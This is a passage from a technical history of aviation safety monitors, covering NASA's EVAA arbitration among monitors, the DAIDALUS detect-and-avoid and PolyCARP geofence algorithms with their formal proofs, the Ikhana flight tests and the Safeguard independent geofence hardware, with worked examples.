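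That later work was with Volocopter, a German aircraft manufacturer, and included a test flight of its VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry 200 kg. The monitor ran in the ground station and reported to the remote pilot. The team had first tested its rules on logs, then in simulation and on the aircraft's hardware. They kept the rules unchanged after the log stage and adapted only the code that fed in the data. They also used RTLola to check equipment from an outside supplier. One rule required a remote-control computer to switch to the secondary controller within 200 milliseconds of losing its main one.

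### From an alarm to a response

In all these tests the monitors checked conventional software and sensors, not neural networks, and none took control of the aircraft. The superARTIS replay was open-loop, so the monitor's output could not affect the helicopter. In the plan for ICAROUS, the monitor would alert the operator to a violation, and the operator would then return the aircraft to a safe state. Dutle and colleagues wrote that runtime verification "cannot enforce the correct operation of a system".

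In the climb example, the monitor reports at second 30 that the aircraft has not climbed, but the right response depends on the cause. If the motor has lost power, raising the nose could stall the aircraft, and it may need to glide down and land. If the climb-rate sensor has failed, the aircraft may be climbing normally and need no correction. The formula does not distinguish between these cases. R2U2's diagnosis can help narrow down the cause, but a backup controller still has to fly the manoeuvre.

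Pike and colleagues used the term "steering problem" for deciding how to respond to a detected fault. They left it unsolved, noting that random hardware failures and design errors need different responses. Schumann and colleagues listed possible responses, including changing mode, flying a pre-programmed route and making an emergency landing. Baumeister and colleagues suggested automatic contingency measures as the next step after the VoloDrone flight.

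Copilot users can already attach a response to a violation, because they supply the function that each trigger calls. As Goodloe and colleagues explained, that function can start a recovery manoeuvre or publish the violation for other onboard software to act on. CopilotVerifier does not check the function. Its proof assumes that the function has no memory errors and does not change the monitor's data, and it does not cover whether the manoeuvre is safe from the aircraft's current state. Engineers have to establish that separately for every response. They also have to decide what happens when two monitors trigger opposite manoeuvres, a problem that NASA worked on in a system called EVAA.

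## NASA's EVAA and choosing among safety monitors, 2012 to 2021

A drone may carry separate monitors for terrain, its geofence and nearby aircraft, plus a system that picks a landing site if the motor fails. Each has its own manoeuvre, but the autopilot can fly only one at a time. With a hill on the left and another aircraft on the right, for example, the terrain monitor calls for a right turn and the traffic monitor for a left turn.

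The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), from NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center (formerly Dryden), runs safety monitors side by side and chooses which one controls the aircraft. It grew out of Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-avoidance system. Research on the fighter version ended in 2011, and from 2012 the team restructured the software to work on any type of aircraft, according to Hook and Skoog in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. Mark Skoog, who led the work, had been developing automatic safety systems since the 1980s.

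A light aircraft facing a ridge may lack the power to climb over it. The new version, the improved Ground Collision Avoidance System (iGCAS), therefore evaluates turns as well as climbs. It acts when the last good escape maneuver is about to become unavailable. NASA's *Research, Technology, and Engineering Report* (2022) lists tests on small drones, a Cirrus SR22 and a Cozy Mark IV, with the software running on a mobile device. By 2021 the team was using the same code for terrain, obstacles, other aircraft and airspace boundaries.

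### Why the monitors are separate

Skoog argued in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), a podcast interview, that a single program handling every hazard at once would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was meant to supervise. Pilots scan for hazards one at a time, checking first the ground and then the traffic.

*Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy* (Skoog, 2016) limits each module to a single safety function. Testers can check the terrain monitor without simulating traffic, and engineers can add a monitor without rewriting the others. However, no monitor accounts for the others' requirements. In EVAA's first version, the team left the monitors unconnected to see how they would interact.

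### From a hazard to a command

EVAA handles a hazard in these steps:

1. Each monitor compares the aircraft's predicted path with its own limit.
2. A monitor that detects an imminent breach requests a manoeuvre. It also calculates the consequence of not getting control, using a shared set of "rules of behavior".
3. A function called the Moral Compass compares the consequences and selects the monitor with the highest one.
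4. A switch disconnects the primary controller, which may be a human pilot or a program that follows waypoints.
5. A piece of software called the coupler translates the selected manoeuvre into commands for the aircraft's autopilot.
6. Once the danger has passed, the primary controller gets the aircraft back, unless another monitor still needs it.

The flight executive is the software that manages this switching. The backup controller is usually the aircraft's existing autopilot, which flies the manoeuvre a monitor has requested. Engineers can therefore move EVAA to a new aircraft with a new coupler and a new model of how that aircraft turns and climbs.

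The Moral Compass applies a priority order that people have programmed and does no moral reasoning. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* gives the order as human safety, then property, then the mission, and adds that EVAA may let an uncrewed aircraft be destroyed to avoid a piloted one. For an uncrewed aircraft, Skoog's 2018 slides, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, classed a mid-air collision as loss of life, hitting the ground as loss of property, and failing to keep a proper distance from traffic as only a breach of good behaviour.

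EVAA also has an integrity manager, which runs health checks, tests whether changing sensor data are consistent, and checks the safety monitors' outputs. A second switch deals with degraded systems so that the monitors can keep working during an emergency such as a forced landing.

The standards body ASTM International published a runtime assurance standard in October 2017 that drew partly on this work. The standard's illustration showed one safety monitor and one switch. EVAA shows how much a designer has to add to that arrangement when there are several monitors.

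### A cliff beside a no-fly zone

Suppose a drone at 400 feet is flying at 45 knots (23 m/s) towards a cliff that rises to 600 feet. It must clear the terrain by 100 feet. Higher ground blocks any escape to the right, and a no-fly zone begins 50 m to the left. The speed and clearance match one of NASA's small-drone tests, but the rest is invented.

To pass over the cliff, the drone has to climb 300 feet, or 91 m. At 3 m/s this takes about 30 seconds, during which it covers 700 m. Once it is closer than that, the only escape is a left turn. At 30 degrees of bank the turn has a radius of

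v² / (g tan 30°) = 23² / (9.81 × 0.577), or roughly 95 m.

Adding the clearance of about 30 m, the terrain monitor must start the turn 125 m from the cliff. A quarter-turn carries the drone 95 m to the left, which is 45 m inside the no-fly zone. Assume that the rules treat crossing the boundary as a breach of behaviour:

| Part of EVAA | Request | Consequence if refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
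| Terrain monitor | Turn left | Loss of the drone | Gets control |
| Geofence monitor | Stay out of the zone | Breach of an airspace rule | Overruled |
| Waypoint follower | Continue ahead | Mission delayed | Overruled |

The terrain monitor gets control because losing the drone ranks as a worse consequence than breaking the airspace rule. After the turn, the terrain monitor no longer needs control. The geofence monitor, which now has the highest consequence, steers the drone out of the zone, and then waypoint following resumes.

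The result changes if a piloted aircraft is in the zone and the drone would hit it by turning left. The traffic monitor then reports a possible loss of life and outranks the terrain monitor, so the drone hits the cliff. If the drone were carrying passengers, both monitors would report loss of life, and the rules would need a way to break the tie.

Earlier, at 800 m from the cliff, the drone could still have climbed over it without entering the zone. But a terrain monitor that has no information about the zone and waits for its last possible escape would not act in time to use that route. EVAA's second version added in-flight route replanning, which could resolve such a conflict before any monitor has to intervene. Skoog's diagram of that version also lists "non-viable maneuvers by consequence", which suggests that monitors could rule out an escape as well as request one.

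### The small-drone flights

EVAA first flew on a small drone in May 2017, two months after the team finished the code. The primary controller was conventional waypoint-following software. Two monitors could override it, one to enforce the geofence and one to prevent collisions with the ground or obstacles. In one test, a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone placed conflicting demands on the aircraft, and control switched among the waypoint follower and the two monitors.

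This showed that the switching worked in flight, but Skoog's slides don't give the number of runs or the distances by which the drone cleared the obstacle. Skoog had originally hoped that an emergency-response drone would fly part of a mission in early 2018 with no radio link and no safety pilot, but the later slides list no such flight.

### Resilient Autonomy and the HQ-90

The second version of EVAA was part of Resilient Autonomy, a NASA project with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Defense Department. It added monitors for other aircraft, obstacle spacing and "well clear", a defined separation between aircraft that is larger than the distance that counts as a near miss. The team planned to test it on the HQ-90, a drone of about 120 pounds that takes off vertically, flies on wings and can stay in the air for 12 hours or more.

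They divided the software into four builds:

- Build one only read the sensors.
- Build two could fly an avoidance manoeuvre, but only when a person threw a switch. This let engineers measure how much room each manoeuvre took.
- Build three added automatic avoidance of the ground and other aircraft.
- Build four added the remaining monitors, including those for geofences and forced landings.

The team was preparing to flight-test build two when California issued its stay-at-home order in 2020, so they moved the work to simulators in their homes. For one demonstration, the software lead, Ethan Williams, flew a simulated aircraft with a joystick while officials watched by video call. EVAA ran on its real flight hardware, received sensor signals from the simulator, and took control when it detected a hazard. Skoog said one person had to do the flying and all the support work that a test team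 would normally share.

The first HQ-90 arrived at Armstrong on 30 September 2020. According to NASA's 2022 report, two HQ-90s, including one modified for EVAA, made basic functional flights, but the pandemic prevented the team from carrying out the planned EVAA flight tests. When the project ended in 2021, the Defense Department was making plans to fund EVAA flights on the HQ-90 in 2022. Neither the 2022 report nor NASA's closing account of the project describes EVAA avoiding a hazard on an HQ-90 in flight.

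The evidence for the full set of monitors therefore comes from simulation. NASA reported that EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a far better rate than required by the standards then under consideration for small drones. In rural and wilderness areas, its forced-landing system was at least as safe as a human pilot landing by line of sight. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reported that EVAA also resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards.

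### One monitor on piloted aircraft

The terrain monitor got further flight testing, with human pilots as the primary controllers. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) described 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, in which EVAA's ground-avoidance module worked through a commercial autopilot and autothrottle. The module caused few nuisance activations, even at 500 feet and around airports.

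A version of the same monitor performed worse on a much larger set of recorded flights. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, a study for the FAA, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) first tested it in over 60,000 simulated conditions and found that it prevented 98.5% of ground collisions. They then ran it on position data from more than 8,000 real flights. It would have intervened unnecessarily on over 30% of them, mostly near airports. Some activations came during touch-and-go landings and practice emergency landings. At least one came from an altitude error in the recorded data, so the rate partly reflects the recordings. Hook and colleagues still concluded that the monitor needed more tuning.

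False alarms matter more when several monitors trigger at once. If the terrain monitor wrongly predicts a crash while the geofence monitor correctly predicts a boundary violation, the Moral Compass gives control to the terrain monitor, because a crash is the worse consequence. The aircraft can then make the wrong manoeuvre even though the ranking is sensible.

### The Sikorsky helicopters

From March 2022 to October 2023, NASA flew EVAA on two Sikorsky helicopters, an S-76B and an S-70 Black Hawk, in partnership with the manufacturer and DARPA. Both helicopters had pilots aboard. Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues (2024) reported 71.7 flight hours in 23 missions in *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS*.

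EVAA served mainly as middleware, software that connects other programs to the aircraft. NASA's researchers could plug in a program for avoiding traffic or planning routes without connecting it directly to Sikorsky's system. EVAA also flew the two helicopters into planned conflicts, and both reached the meeting point within three seconds of the intended time. Some routes brought them within 0.1 nautical miles of each other, so at least one pilot had to keep the other helicopter in sight whenever they were closer than 0.75 nautical miles.

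In the final series, the team flew 33 encounters to test a collision-avoidance program and 34 to test a route planner. They also tested iGCAS twice, once in a shallow descent towards Long Island Sound and once against a virtual wall 3,000 feet high. Only one of the research programs was active at a time, so the campaign did not test the Moral Compass's choice between competing monitors.

EVAA was designed to be the trusted system around an untrusted controller, but here NASA's software was the untrusted part. Sikorsky's automation system checked that software's commands, and if they reached a design limit, the helicopter reverted to its safety-critical flight control software. The pilots could also take over. As on VISTA, these safeguards meant that the experimental software didn't need the full verification required for safety-critical code.

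Having pilots as a safeguard proved useful. On the first automatic approach, the helicopter failed to level off at 30 feet as planned because a mismatch between altitude references made the software treat it as higher than it was. The crew corrected the error manually. In other flights, EVAA's adjustments to keep to a tight schedule in the wind made the helicopters pitch up and down by about 5 or 6 degrees every five seconds. Pilots disengaged the automation in a few cases.

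### Who sets the priorities

A fixed order is easy to inspect because the same inputs always produce the same choice. A regulator can read the rules, work out which monitor should take priority in a given case, and check that it does.

The order may still be wrong for a case that its designers did not foresee. In the cliff example, the drone enters the no-fly zone to avoid crashing, which is reasonable if the zone protects nesting birds. If the zone covers a crowded stadium, letting the drone hit the cliff may be better. The geofence monitor can distinguish the two zones only if someone has assigned them different consequences. Also, if the ranks reflect only severity and not likelihood, a small risk to a person outranks the certain loss of an aircraft.

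Skoog told Aviation Week that EVAA does not prescribe the weights but accepts rules from a regulator or whoever else has authority over the airspace. The rules could change during a flight, for example when a delivery drone flies from open country into a city with its own limits on noise and privacy. Once someone notices a bad ranking, the authority can correct it without rewriting the monitors.

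The developers tested the aircraft in many hazardous situations, both in simulation and in flight. Skoog compared this to a parent handing over the car keys once a teenager has shown they can follow the rules. He proposed requiring a body of evidence that the aircraft follows the rules as reliably as a human pilot. But such tests can expose a bad ranking only if they include a situation where the ranking matters.

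Skoog later founded a company that developed a similar design with Shield AI, a maker of autonomy software. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes two flight tests of this design. In August 2025, a ground-avoidance monitor stopped Shield AI's AI-enabled software from flying a remote-control aircraft into simulated terrain. That November, another aircraft was caught between terrain and traffic on its right, and avoided both by climbing to the left. This manoeuvre met the requirements of both monitors, so the system did not have to override either one.

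## DAIDALUS and PolyCARP, verified avoidance and geofencing algorithms, from 2013

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center wrote geometric algorithms for traffic and geofence monitors and proved their logic mathematically. DAIDALUS (Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) works out whether another aircraft is too close. PolyCARP, a package for calculations with polygons, works out whether an aircraft is still inside a boundary. Both are conventional software with no learned parts.

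### A definition of "well clear"

Pilots are responsible for seeing other aircraft and staying "well clear" of them, a distance they judge by eye. Even so, the FAA reported more than forty midair collisions between January 2009 and December 2013, according to Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues in *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*.

A remote pilot cannot look out of the window, so sensors have to find the traffic and software has to judge whether it is too close. Engineers call this detect and avoid. Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015) pointed out in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria* that it needs a numerical definition of "well clear". If the definition protects too small a space, pilots and air traffic controllers worry, and if it protects too large a space, drones disrupt the traffic around them.

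The Langley team started from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when a collision is near. According to NASA's project page, the team published an analysis of the TCAS II algorithm in August 2013 and a family of well-clear definitions in 2014. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, described the resulting software in 2015. With its default settings, two aircraft are no longer well clear when both of these conditions hold:

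- Horizontal: they are within 4,000 feet of each other. Alternatively, they are converging, would pass within 4,000 feet on their present courses, and have a "modified tau" of 35 seconds or less.
- Vertical: their altitudes differ by 450 feet or less.

Modified tau is an adjusted estimate of the time left. The obvious estimate, distance divided by closing speed, gives a late warning when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 10 knots, it stays above 35 seconds until the aircraft are only about 600 feet apart. Modified tau reaches zero at a chosen distance D, here 4,000 feet, instead of at the point of collision:

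modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r c)

Here r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft and c is the rate at which it is shrinking.

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude approach head-on at a combined 300 knots, or 506 feet per second. At 24,000 feet apart, modified tau is (24,000² − 4,000²) / (24,000 × 506), or about 46 seconds, so they are still well clear. They stop being well clear when modified tau falls below the 35-second threshold, which happens at about 18,600 feet apart, about 37 seconds before they would meet.

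The same calculation for other head-on or overtaking cases shows how the definition changes from a limit on distance to a limit on time as the closing speed rises:

| Closing speed | Distance at which well clear ends | Distance at which simple time to collision is 35 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 4,300 ft | 600 ft |
| 100 knots | 7,900 ft | 5,900 ft |
| 300 knots | 18,600 ft | 17,700 ft |
| 500 knots | 30,100 ft | 29,500 ft |

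The vertical condition can also include a time limit, based on how soon the two aircraft will reach the same altitude. The default limit is zero seconds, which switches it off. An intruder 1,000 feet above the drone and descending at 3,000 feet per minute therefore still counts as well clear, although it will be level with the drone in 20 seconds. DAIDALUS can still warn about it because it also predicts future conflicts.

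### From a prediction to a choice of headings

DAIDALUS is a software library that runs inside another program, which supplies the positions and velocities of the drone and the surrounding traffic. At each time step, for example once a second, it does the following:

1. It projects every aircraft forward in a straight line at constant speed and calculates when each intruder would stop and start being well clear.
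2. It assigns each intruder an alert level. Under a 2020 version of the software, the levels are preventive, corrective and warning, each with its own thresholds.
3. It works out which changes of heading, speed, climb rate or altitude would lead to a loss of well clear. It groups them into ranges called bands, which a display can show to the remote pilot.
4. If no manoeuvre can prevent a loss of well clear, or it has already happened, it calculates recovery bands, the manoeuvres that would restore separation soonest.

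In the head-on example at 24,000 feet, step 1 predicts that the aircraft will lose well clear in about 11 seconds and regain it about 55 seconds from now, when they have passed each other and are 4,000 feet apart again.

For step 3, suppose each aircraft is flying at 150 knots. If the drone turns by an angle θ, the two will pass at a distance of 24,000 × sin(θ/2) feet. To pass more than 4,000 feet apart, the drone has to turn by more than 19 degrees, so the band covers all headings within 19 degrees of its present one. When the aircraft are 18,600 feet apart, the band has widened to 25 degrees on each side. These figures assume an instant turn. DAIDALUS can allow for the time a turn takes, with a default rate of 3 degrees per second, which widens the bands somewhat. With several intruders, it combines their bands, and only the headings outside all of them are free of conflict.

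A band can also appear when the current course is safe. For example, if an intruder is flying parallel to the drone on its right, a band on the right warns the pilot not to turn that way.

The quickest way to regain separation may first bring the aircraft closer together, so DAIDALUS rejects any recovery manoeuvre that breaks a smaller minimum separation on the way. If no manoeuvre qualifies, the newer version reduces this minimum in steps, down to the separation that defines a near collision. If none qualifies even then, it reports that no recovery manoeuvre exists. The designers also made the recovery bands compatible with TCAS, so that the pilot does not get one instruction to climb and another to descend.

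NASA's documentation for version 2 describes two further outputs. One is a specific suggestion, such as the nearest conflict-free heading to the left or right. The other is the time left before a given type of manoeuvre can no longer prevent a loss of well clear. This limit is similar to the trigger for NASA's ground-avoidance system, which is based on the last escape manoeuvre.

In runtime assurance terms, DAIDALUS is a monitor that also recommends a response. The remote pilot is the primary controller and decides whether to follow the guidance, unless another program connects DAIDALUS to the autopilot.

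### Inside or outside a polygon

PolyCARP represents a geofence as a polygon on the map, with a minimum and maximum altitude. One method checks whether the aircraft is inside the polygon by drawing a line from its position straight up the map and counting the sides the line crosses. The aircraft is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

This method fails if the line passes through a corner, because a program might count one crossing, two or none where the two sides meet. A side parallel to the line causes a similar problem. *The MINERVA Software Development Process* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, 2018) explains that PolyCARP shifts the corners by a small buffer distance to keep them away from the line. PolyCARP first checks that the polygon's corners are listed anticlockwise, that no two separate sides come within the buffer distance of each other, and that neighbouring sides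 do not meet at a very sharp angle.

Another method calculates the winding number, which is how many times the boundary goes around the aircraft. The software draws an east–west and a north–south axis through the aircraft, then follows the boundary anticlockwise. It adds one each time a side crosses an axis anticlockwise and subtracts one for each clockwise crossing. If the aircraft is in the middle of a square, each of the four sides can cross one axis, for a total of 4. If the square lies entirely to the east, one side crosses the east–west axis anticlockwise and another crosses it clockwise, so the total is 0 and the aircraft is outside.

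The calculation is exact on paper, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, Moscato, Titolo and colleagues found a point outside the polygon that the computer placed inside, because it calculated a total of 4 instead of 0. The point was almost exactly on a side of the polygon, so a buffer around the boundary would have covered this case. They also found that the contribution of a single side could be wrong when the point was far from that side. They conjectured that errors on other sides cancel these out, but nobody had proved it.

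Their solution was a version of the program that returns a warning whenever rounding might change the result of a test. For coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, the rounding error in the difference between two coordinates is less than four trillionths of a unit, so a test of that difference should rarely cause a warning. The software that uses the result still needs a rule for handling a warning.

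A geofence monitor also has to act before the aircraft reaches the boundary. In the simplest case, a drone 60 m from a straight side and approaching it at 12 m/s will reach it in 5 seconds. The software then has to check that the drone's path meets the side rather than passing beyond a corner. Narkawicz and Hagen, in *Algorithms for Collision Detection Between a Point and a Moving Polygon*, proved formulas that also work when the polygon moves. They developed the formulas to help aircraft avoid storms, but a geofence can be treated as a polygon with zero speed.

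If the aircraft has already crossed the boundary, PolyCARP suggests a recovery point. It finds the nearest point on the boundary and places the recovery point a set distance beyond it, at a right angle to the boundary. Near a corner, this point may be on the wrong side of another edge, so the software tries a different direction. If that also fails, it returns the aircraft's own position, which an autopilot must not mistake for a successful recovery.

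NASA's ICAROUS software uses PolyCARP to monitor drones' geofences. Other designs run the geofence on separate hardware, so it still works if the autopilot's computer fails.

### What the team proved

The Langley team wrote the algorithms in the language of the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a program that checks every step of a proof that people help construct. Such checking is useful for algorithms like PolyCARP's, which use mostly basic algebra but have many special cases that are easy to miss.

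According to one theorem about DAIDALUS's heading bands, the algorithm marks a conflict at a heading step if and only if making that turn would cause a loss of well clear within the lookahead time. It therefore neither misses conflicts nor reports false ones, if the aircraft move as modeled.

Narkawicz and colleagues listed six theorems for PolyCARP. They include these results:

- The test for whether the line crosses a side is true only when it really does, and always then.
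- The test for whether two sides come too close together is equally exact.
- For a well-formed polygon, the side that the algorithm picks as nearest to the aircraft is the nearest.
- A recovery point meant to bring the aircraft back inside is definitely inside.

These theorems are about the algorithms as written in PVS. Programmers translated those algorithms by hand into Java and C++, and for PolyCARP also into Python. To check the translations, the team ran the PVS version and the translated code on the same inputs and compared the results.

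For DAIDALUS, Muñoz and colleagues used 95 difficult encounters developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, averaging 180 time steps each. At each step they compared 400 random points in each band, and counted the bands as different if more than 1% of the points disagreed. They reported that the bands differed in less than 0.1% of the steps.

For PolyCARP, they generated 500 polygons and tested 200 points on each. Many of the points were on or near sides and corners, where errors were most likely. The tests exposed four bugs:

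- In Java, the search for the nearest side skipped the last one. For a point very close to that side, the program suggested a recovery point almost 700 m away instead of about 2 m away.
- In C++, a similar loop skipped the last corner, so the program rejected some valid polygons.
- If no recovery point worked, the code returned the failed candidate instead of the aircraft's own position.
- A check for which way the boundary turned at a corner compared a side with itself, so it always gave the same result.

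All four were translation mistakes, which a proof in PVS could not have revealed. After the programmers fixed them, the comparison found no further disagreements. This is strong evidence for the code but not a proof, because the comparison tested only selected cases.

### What the proofs leave out

The original DAIDALUS proofs also assumed exact arithmetic. Ferreira and colleagues later generated C code for its well-clear module and proved that the code either gives the same answer as the exact version or returns a warning. For example, when two aircraft are flying almost parallel, a tiny rounding error could change the result of the test for whether they are converging. The code can also return a warning when rounding would not have changed the answer. The code generator could not process the whole module within three hours, but it finished in under 15 minutes after the team split the module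 into six cases based on the aircraft's relative motion.

Like any monitor, DAIDALUS depends on accurate data. It does not combine readings from different sensors or filter out errors, so the program that runs it has to do that first. Engineers can enlarge the protected space to allow for the errors that remain. In *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS* (2018), Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle added a way for the software to account for estimates of those errors.

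The model also assumes that intruders do not manoeuvre. Suppose the two aircraft in the earlier example, both at 150 knots and 24,000 feet apart, are instead on parallel courses and would pass 5,000 feet from each other. DAIDALUS predicts no loss of well clear. If the intruder turns 5 degrees towards the drone, the passing distance falls below 4,000 feet. DAIDALUS will detect this at its next update, but the pilot will have less time to respond.

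No theorem about the bands covers intruders' manoeuvres or remote pilots' decisions, and *Detect-and-Avoid*, NASA's analysis of scripted encounters flown in 2019, found that both were leading reasons why avoidance was ineffective.

### The Ikhana flight tests

In 2015 and 2016, NASA tested detect-and-avoid systems on Ikhana, its version of the Predator B, a large remotely piloted aircraft. Crewed aircraft flew planned paths towards it around Edwards Air Force Base. Ikhana's remote pilot was the primary controller and received alerts and guidance on a ground display. In some encounters, Ikhana flew an avoidance manoeuvre automatically.

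The 2015 tests ran from 15 June to 27 July, with one check-out flight and 11 flights to collect data. They included more than 200 encounters with one or two intruders at a time, according to Valkov, Sternberg and Marston, in *Operational Overview for UAS Integration in the NAS Project Flight Test Series*. Ikhana carried three kinds of sensor:

- a prototype radar, which could detect aircraft that broadcast nothing
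- a receiver for the positions that other aircraft broadcast
- TCAS

Honeywell software combined the data. The tests compared avoidance algorithms from Langley, NASA's Ames Research Center and General Atomics, the aircraft's manufacturer. Valkov and colleagues list Langley's algorithm as Stratway+, so the 2016 results are clearer evidence about DAIDALUS than these tests.

NASA (2015) called the automatic avoidance manoeuvre an aviation first. Its programme director at Armstrong, Dennis Hines, described the results as promising but expected minor refinements to the algorithms. In a second part of the tests, the team flew a T-34C training aircraft from a ground station, with a safety pilot aboard, to study how quickly remote pilots responded to alerts amid real and simulated traffic. The researchers ended this part after three data flights because the system did not perform well enough.

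NASA made 19 flights between 26 April and 30 June 2016, with more than 260 encounters. Rees (2016), in *NASA Concludes UAS NAS Integration Flight Tests*, reported that DAIDALUS flew alongside JADEM, the Ames algorithm. The planned encounters included the hardest cases for the draft standard. Murphy (2016), in *UAS in the NAS Flight Test Series 4 Overview*, listed fast intruders, slow intruders that broadcast nothing, and rapid climbs and descents. Only radar could detect an intruder that broadcast nothing, and radar's shorter range left the pilot less time to react.

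The tests also checked that detect-and-avoid guidance worked together with TCAS. In some encounters, Ikhana's autopilot climbed or descended automatically on a TCAS command, whereas DAIDALUS only advised the pilot.

NASA announced that the algorithms had produced the precise alerts the pilot needed to stay well clear. But Vincent wrote in a NASA report on the DAIDALUS flights that alerts came in time "in most instances" and that some alerts and guidance were incorrect, which the team investigated further. The proofs cover only the logic, so wrong guidance in flight could come from the code, the sensor data, the settings or the intruder aircraft's behaviour.

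### A reference for the standard

RTCA, a US organisation that develops aviation standards, published its detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365, in 2017. Shephard Media's *NASA Ikhana flies with detect and avoid avionics* reported that the Ikhana flights were the basis for validating the standard. RTCA included DAIDALUS in an appendix as the reference implementation, a working example of what the standard's requirements mean.

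Manufacturers can compare their own software with the reference software, DAIDALUS, using settings and test encounters that NASA supplies. NASA also used DAIDALUS as a benchmark for another algorithm, ACAS Xu, in Wu's 2018 report from Ames.

Version 2 of DAIDALUS, released in August 2020, supports the revised standard DO-365A, and its documentation includes settings for the later DO-365B. This version can use several definitions of well clear, because thresholds of 4,000 feet and 35 seconds would be impractical near an airport, where aircraft routinely fly closer together.

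A drone can meet the standard without carrying DAIDALUS. Ikhana flew in ordinary US airspace without a chase aircraft in June 2018, and NASA (2018) credited experience from earlier tests, including those in 2015 and 2016. Shephard Media reported that Ikhana's detect-and-avoid system used a conflict prediction and display system, which is the type of software General Atomics had supplied for the earlier comparison. Reliable Robotics' *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* describes more recent tests for the FAA, in which 56 encounters were flown with another algorithm, ACAS Xr.

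## Independent geofence hardware for small drones, from 2015

A verified geofence algorithm such as PolyCARP still needs a working computer and a correct position. On most commercial drones, the geofence is part of the autopilot's software. Dill, Young and Hayhurst pointed out in *SAFEGUARD* (2016) that the two usually share a processor and data sources, so one hardware fault can disable both. If the satellite-navigation receiver's position is off by 50 m, the autopilot steers to the wrong place, and the geofence raises no alarm because it uses the same reading.

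In August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington, D.C. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues used this incident in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* to argue for a geofence that keeps working if the autopilot fails.

Safeguard, from NASA's Langley Research Center, is a separate box that monitors a drone and can end its flight by cutting the power instead of switching to a backup controller. The primary controller is the drone's ordinary autopilot, which is conventional software. Safeguard's designers reasoned that losing a drone with nobody aboard is not in itself a safety catastrophe, but letting it reach a crowd or an airport could be. If a trusted system keeps the drone over an empty field, the rest of the aircraft can use cheaper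 parts.

Safeguard has its own processor, power supply, satellite-navigation receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. It needs no data from the drone's other systems in flight, and optical isolators stop stray signals from entering through its output wires. Where buildings block or reflect satellite signals, it can also use Locata, a positioning system with transmitters on the ground.

### From a boundary to a power cut

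Young, Dill and colleagues, in *SAFEGUARD*, a 2017 paper with the same short title, described three boundaries for each region. The system works as follows:

1. Before the flight, the operator loads one region that the drone must stay inside, any number that it must stay out of, and figures describing how the drone moves. The edge of each region is the hard boundary.
2. At start-up, both of Safeguard's outputs signal a violation until it has confirmed that the drone meets every limit. This prevents a take-off before the system is ready.
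3. In flight, Safeguard repeatedly calculates how far the drone could travel if its motors lost power at that moment.
4. It sets the terminate boundary at that distance from the hard boundary. The warning boundary is further away, by a factor that the operator chooses.
5. If the drone crosses the warning boundary, Safeguard alerts the autopilot or the remote pilot, who can still stop or turn the drone.
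6. If the drone crosses the terminate boundary, Safeguard sends a signal on a separate wire to the mechanism that ends the flight.

On an electric multirotor, this mechanism can be a cable cutter of the kind used in bomb disposal, fitted to a battery lead. On a fuel-burning drone, it can close the fuel line. A sailplane would glide too far without power, so its mechanism also has to force the ailerons and rudder to extreme positions, without using the autopilot.

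### How far a falling drone travels

Without air resistance, a drone that loses power in level flight keeps its forward speed v while it falls from height h. Including a delay before the power cut, it travels

distance = v × (√(2h / g) + delay)

A drone flying at 15 m/s and a height of 60 m takes about 3.5 seconds to fall after its power is cut, and travels about 52 m forward in that time. If half a second passes between the last position reading and the power cut, the drone covers another 8 m, so that reading must be taken at least 60 m from the forbidden area.

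| Height | Speed | Distance during the fall | Distance during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 5 m/s | 12 m | 3 m | 15 m |
| 60 m | 5 m/s | 17 m | 3 m | 20 m |
| 60 m | 15 m/s | 52 m | 8 m | 60 m |
| 120 m | 15 m/s | 74 m | 8 m | 82 m |

Halving a drone's speed halves the horizontal distance it travels while falling, but halving its height reduces that distance by only about 30%. A drone near a boundary therefore gains more room by slowing down than by descending.

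If the operator adds 10 m for wind and chooses a warning factor of 1.5, the terminate boundary at full speed is 70 m from the forbidden area and the warning boundary is 105 m from it. The autopilot then has 2.3 seconds to start braking after the drone crosses the warning boundary. Each 1 m/s of speed the drone loses moves the terminate boundary 4 m closer to the forbidden area. If the drone brakes at 5 m/s², the boundary moves toward the forbidden area at 20 m/s, faster than the drone does, so an autopilot that responds in time avoids the power cut.

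### Proofs and early flights

The Langley team specified Safeguard's main functions in PVS, as they did for DAIDALUS and PolyCARP, and proved many of the smaller functions correct. Dill and colleagues explained that these proofs again assume exact arithmetic, and that the team did not prove the whole method for deciding whether a point is inside a polygon. The team checked the code against the specification in the same way as for PolyCARP. In a separate simulation, the functions correctly classified a million random points.

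The team also developed the software to NASA's Class B standard, which covers mission-critical software for uncrewed spacecraft. They checked the hardware less thoroughly, and several off-the-shelf components had no reliability estimates.

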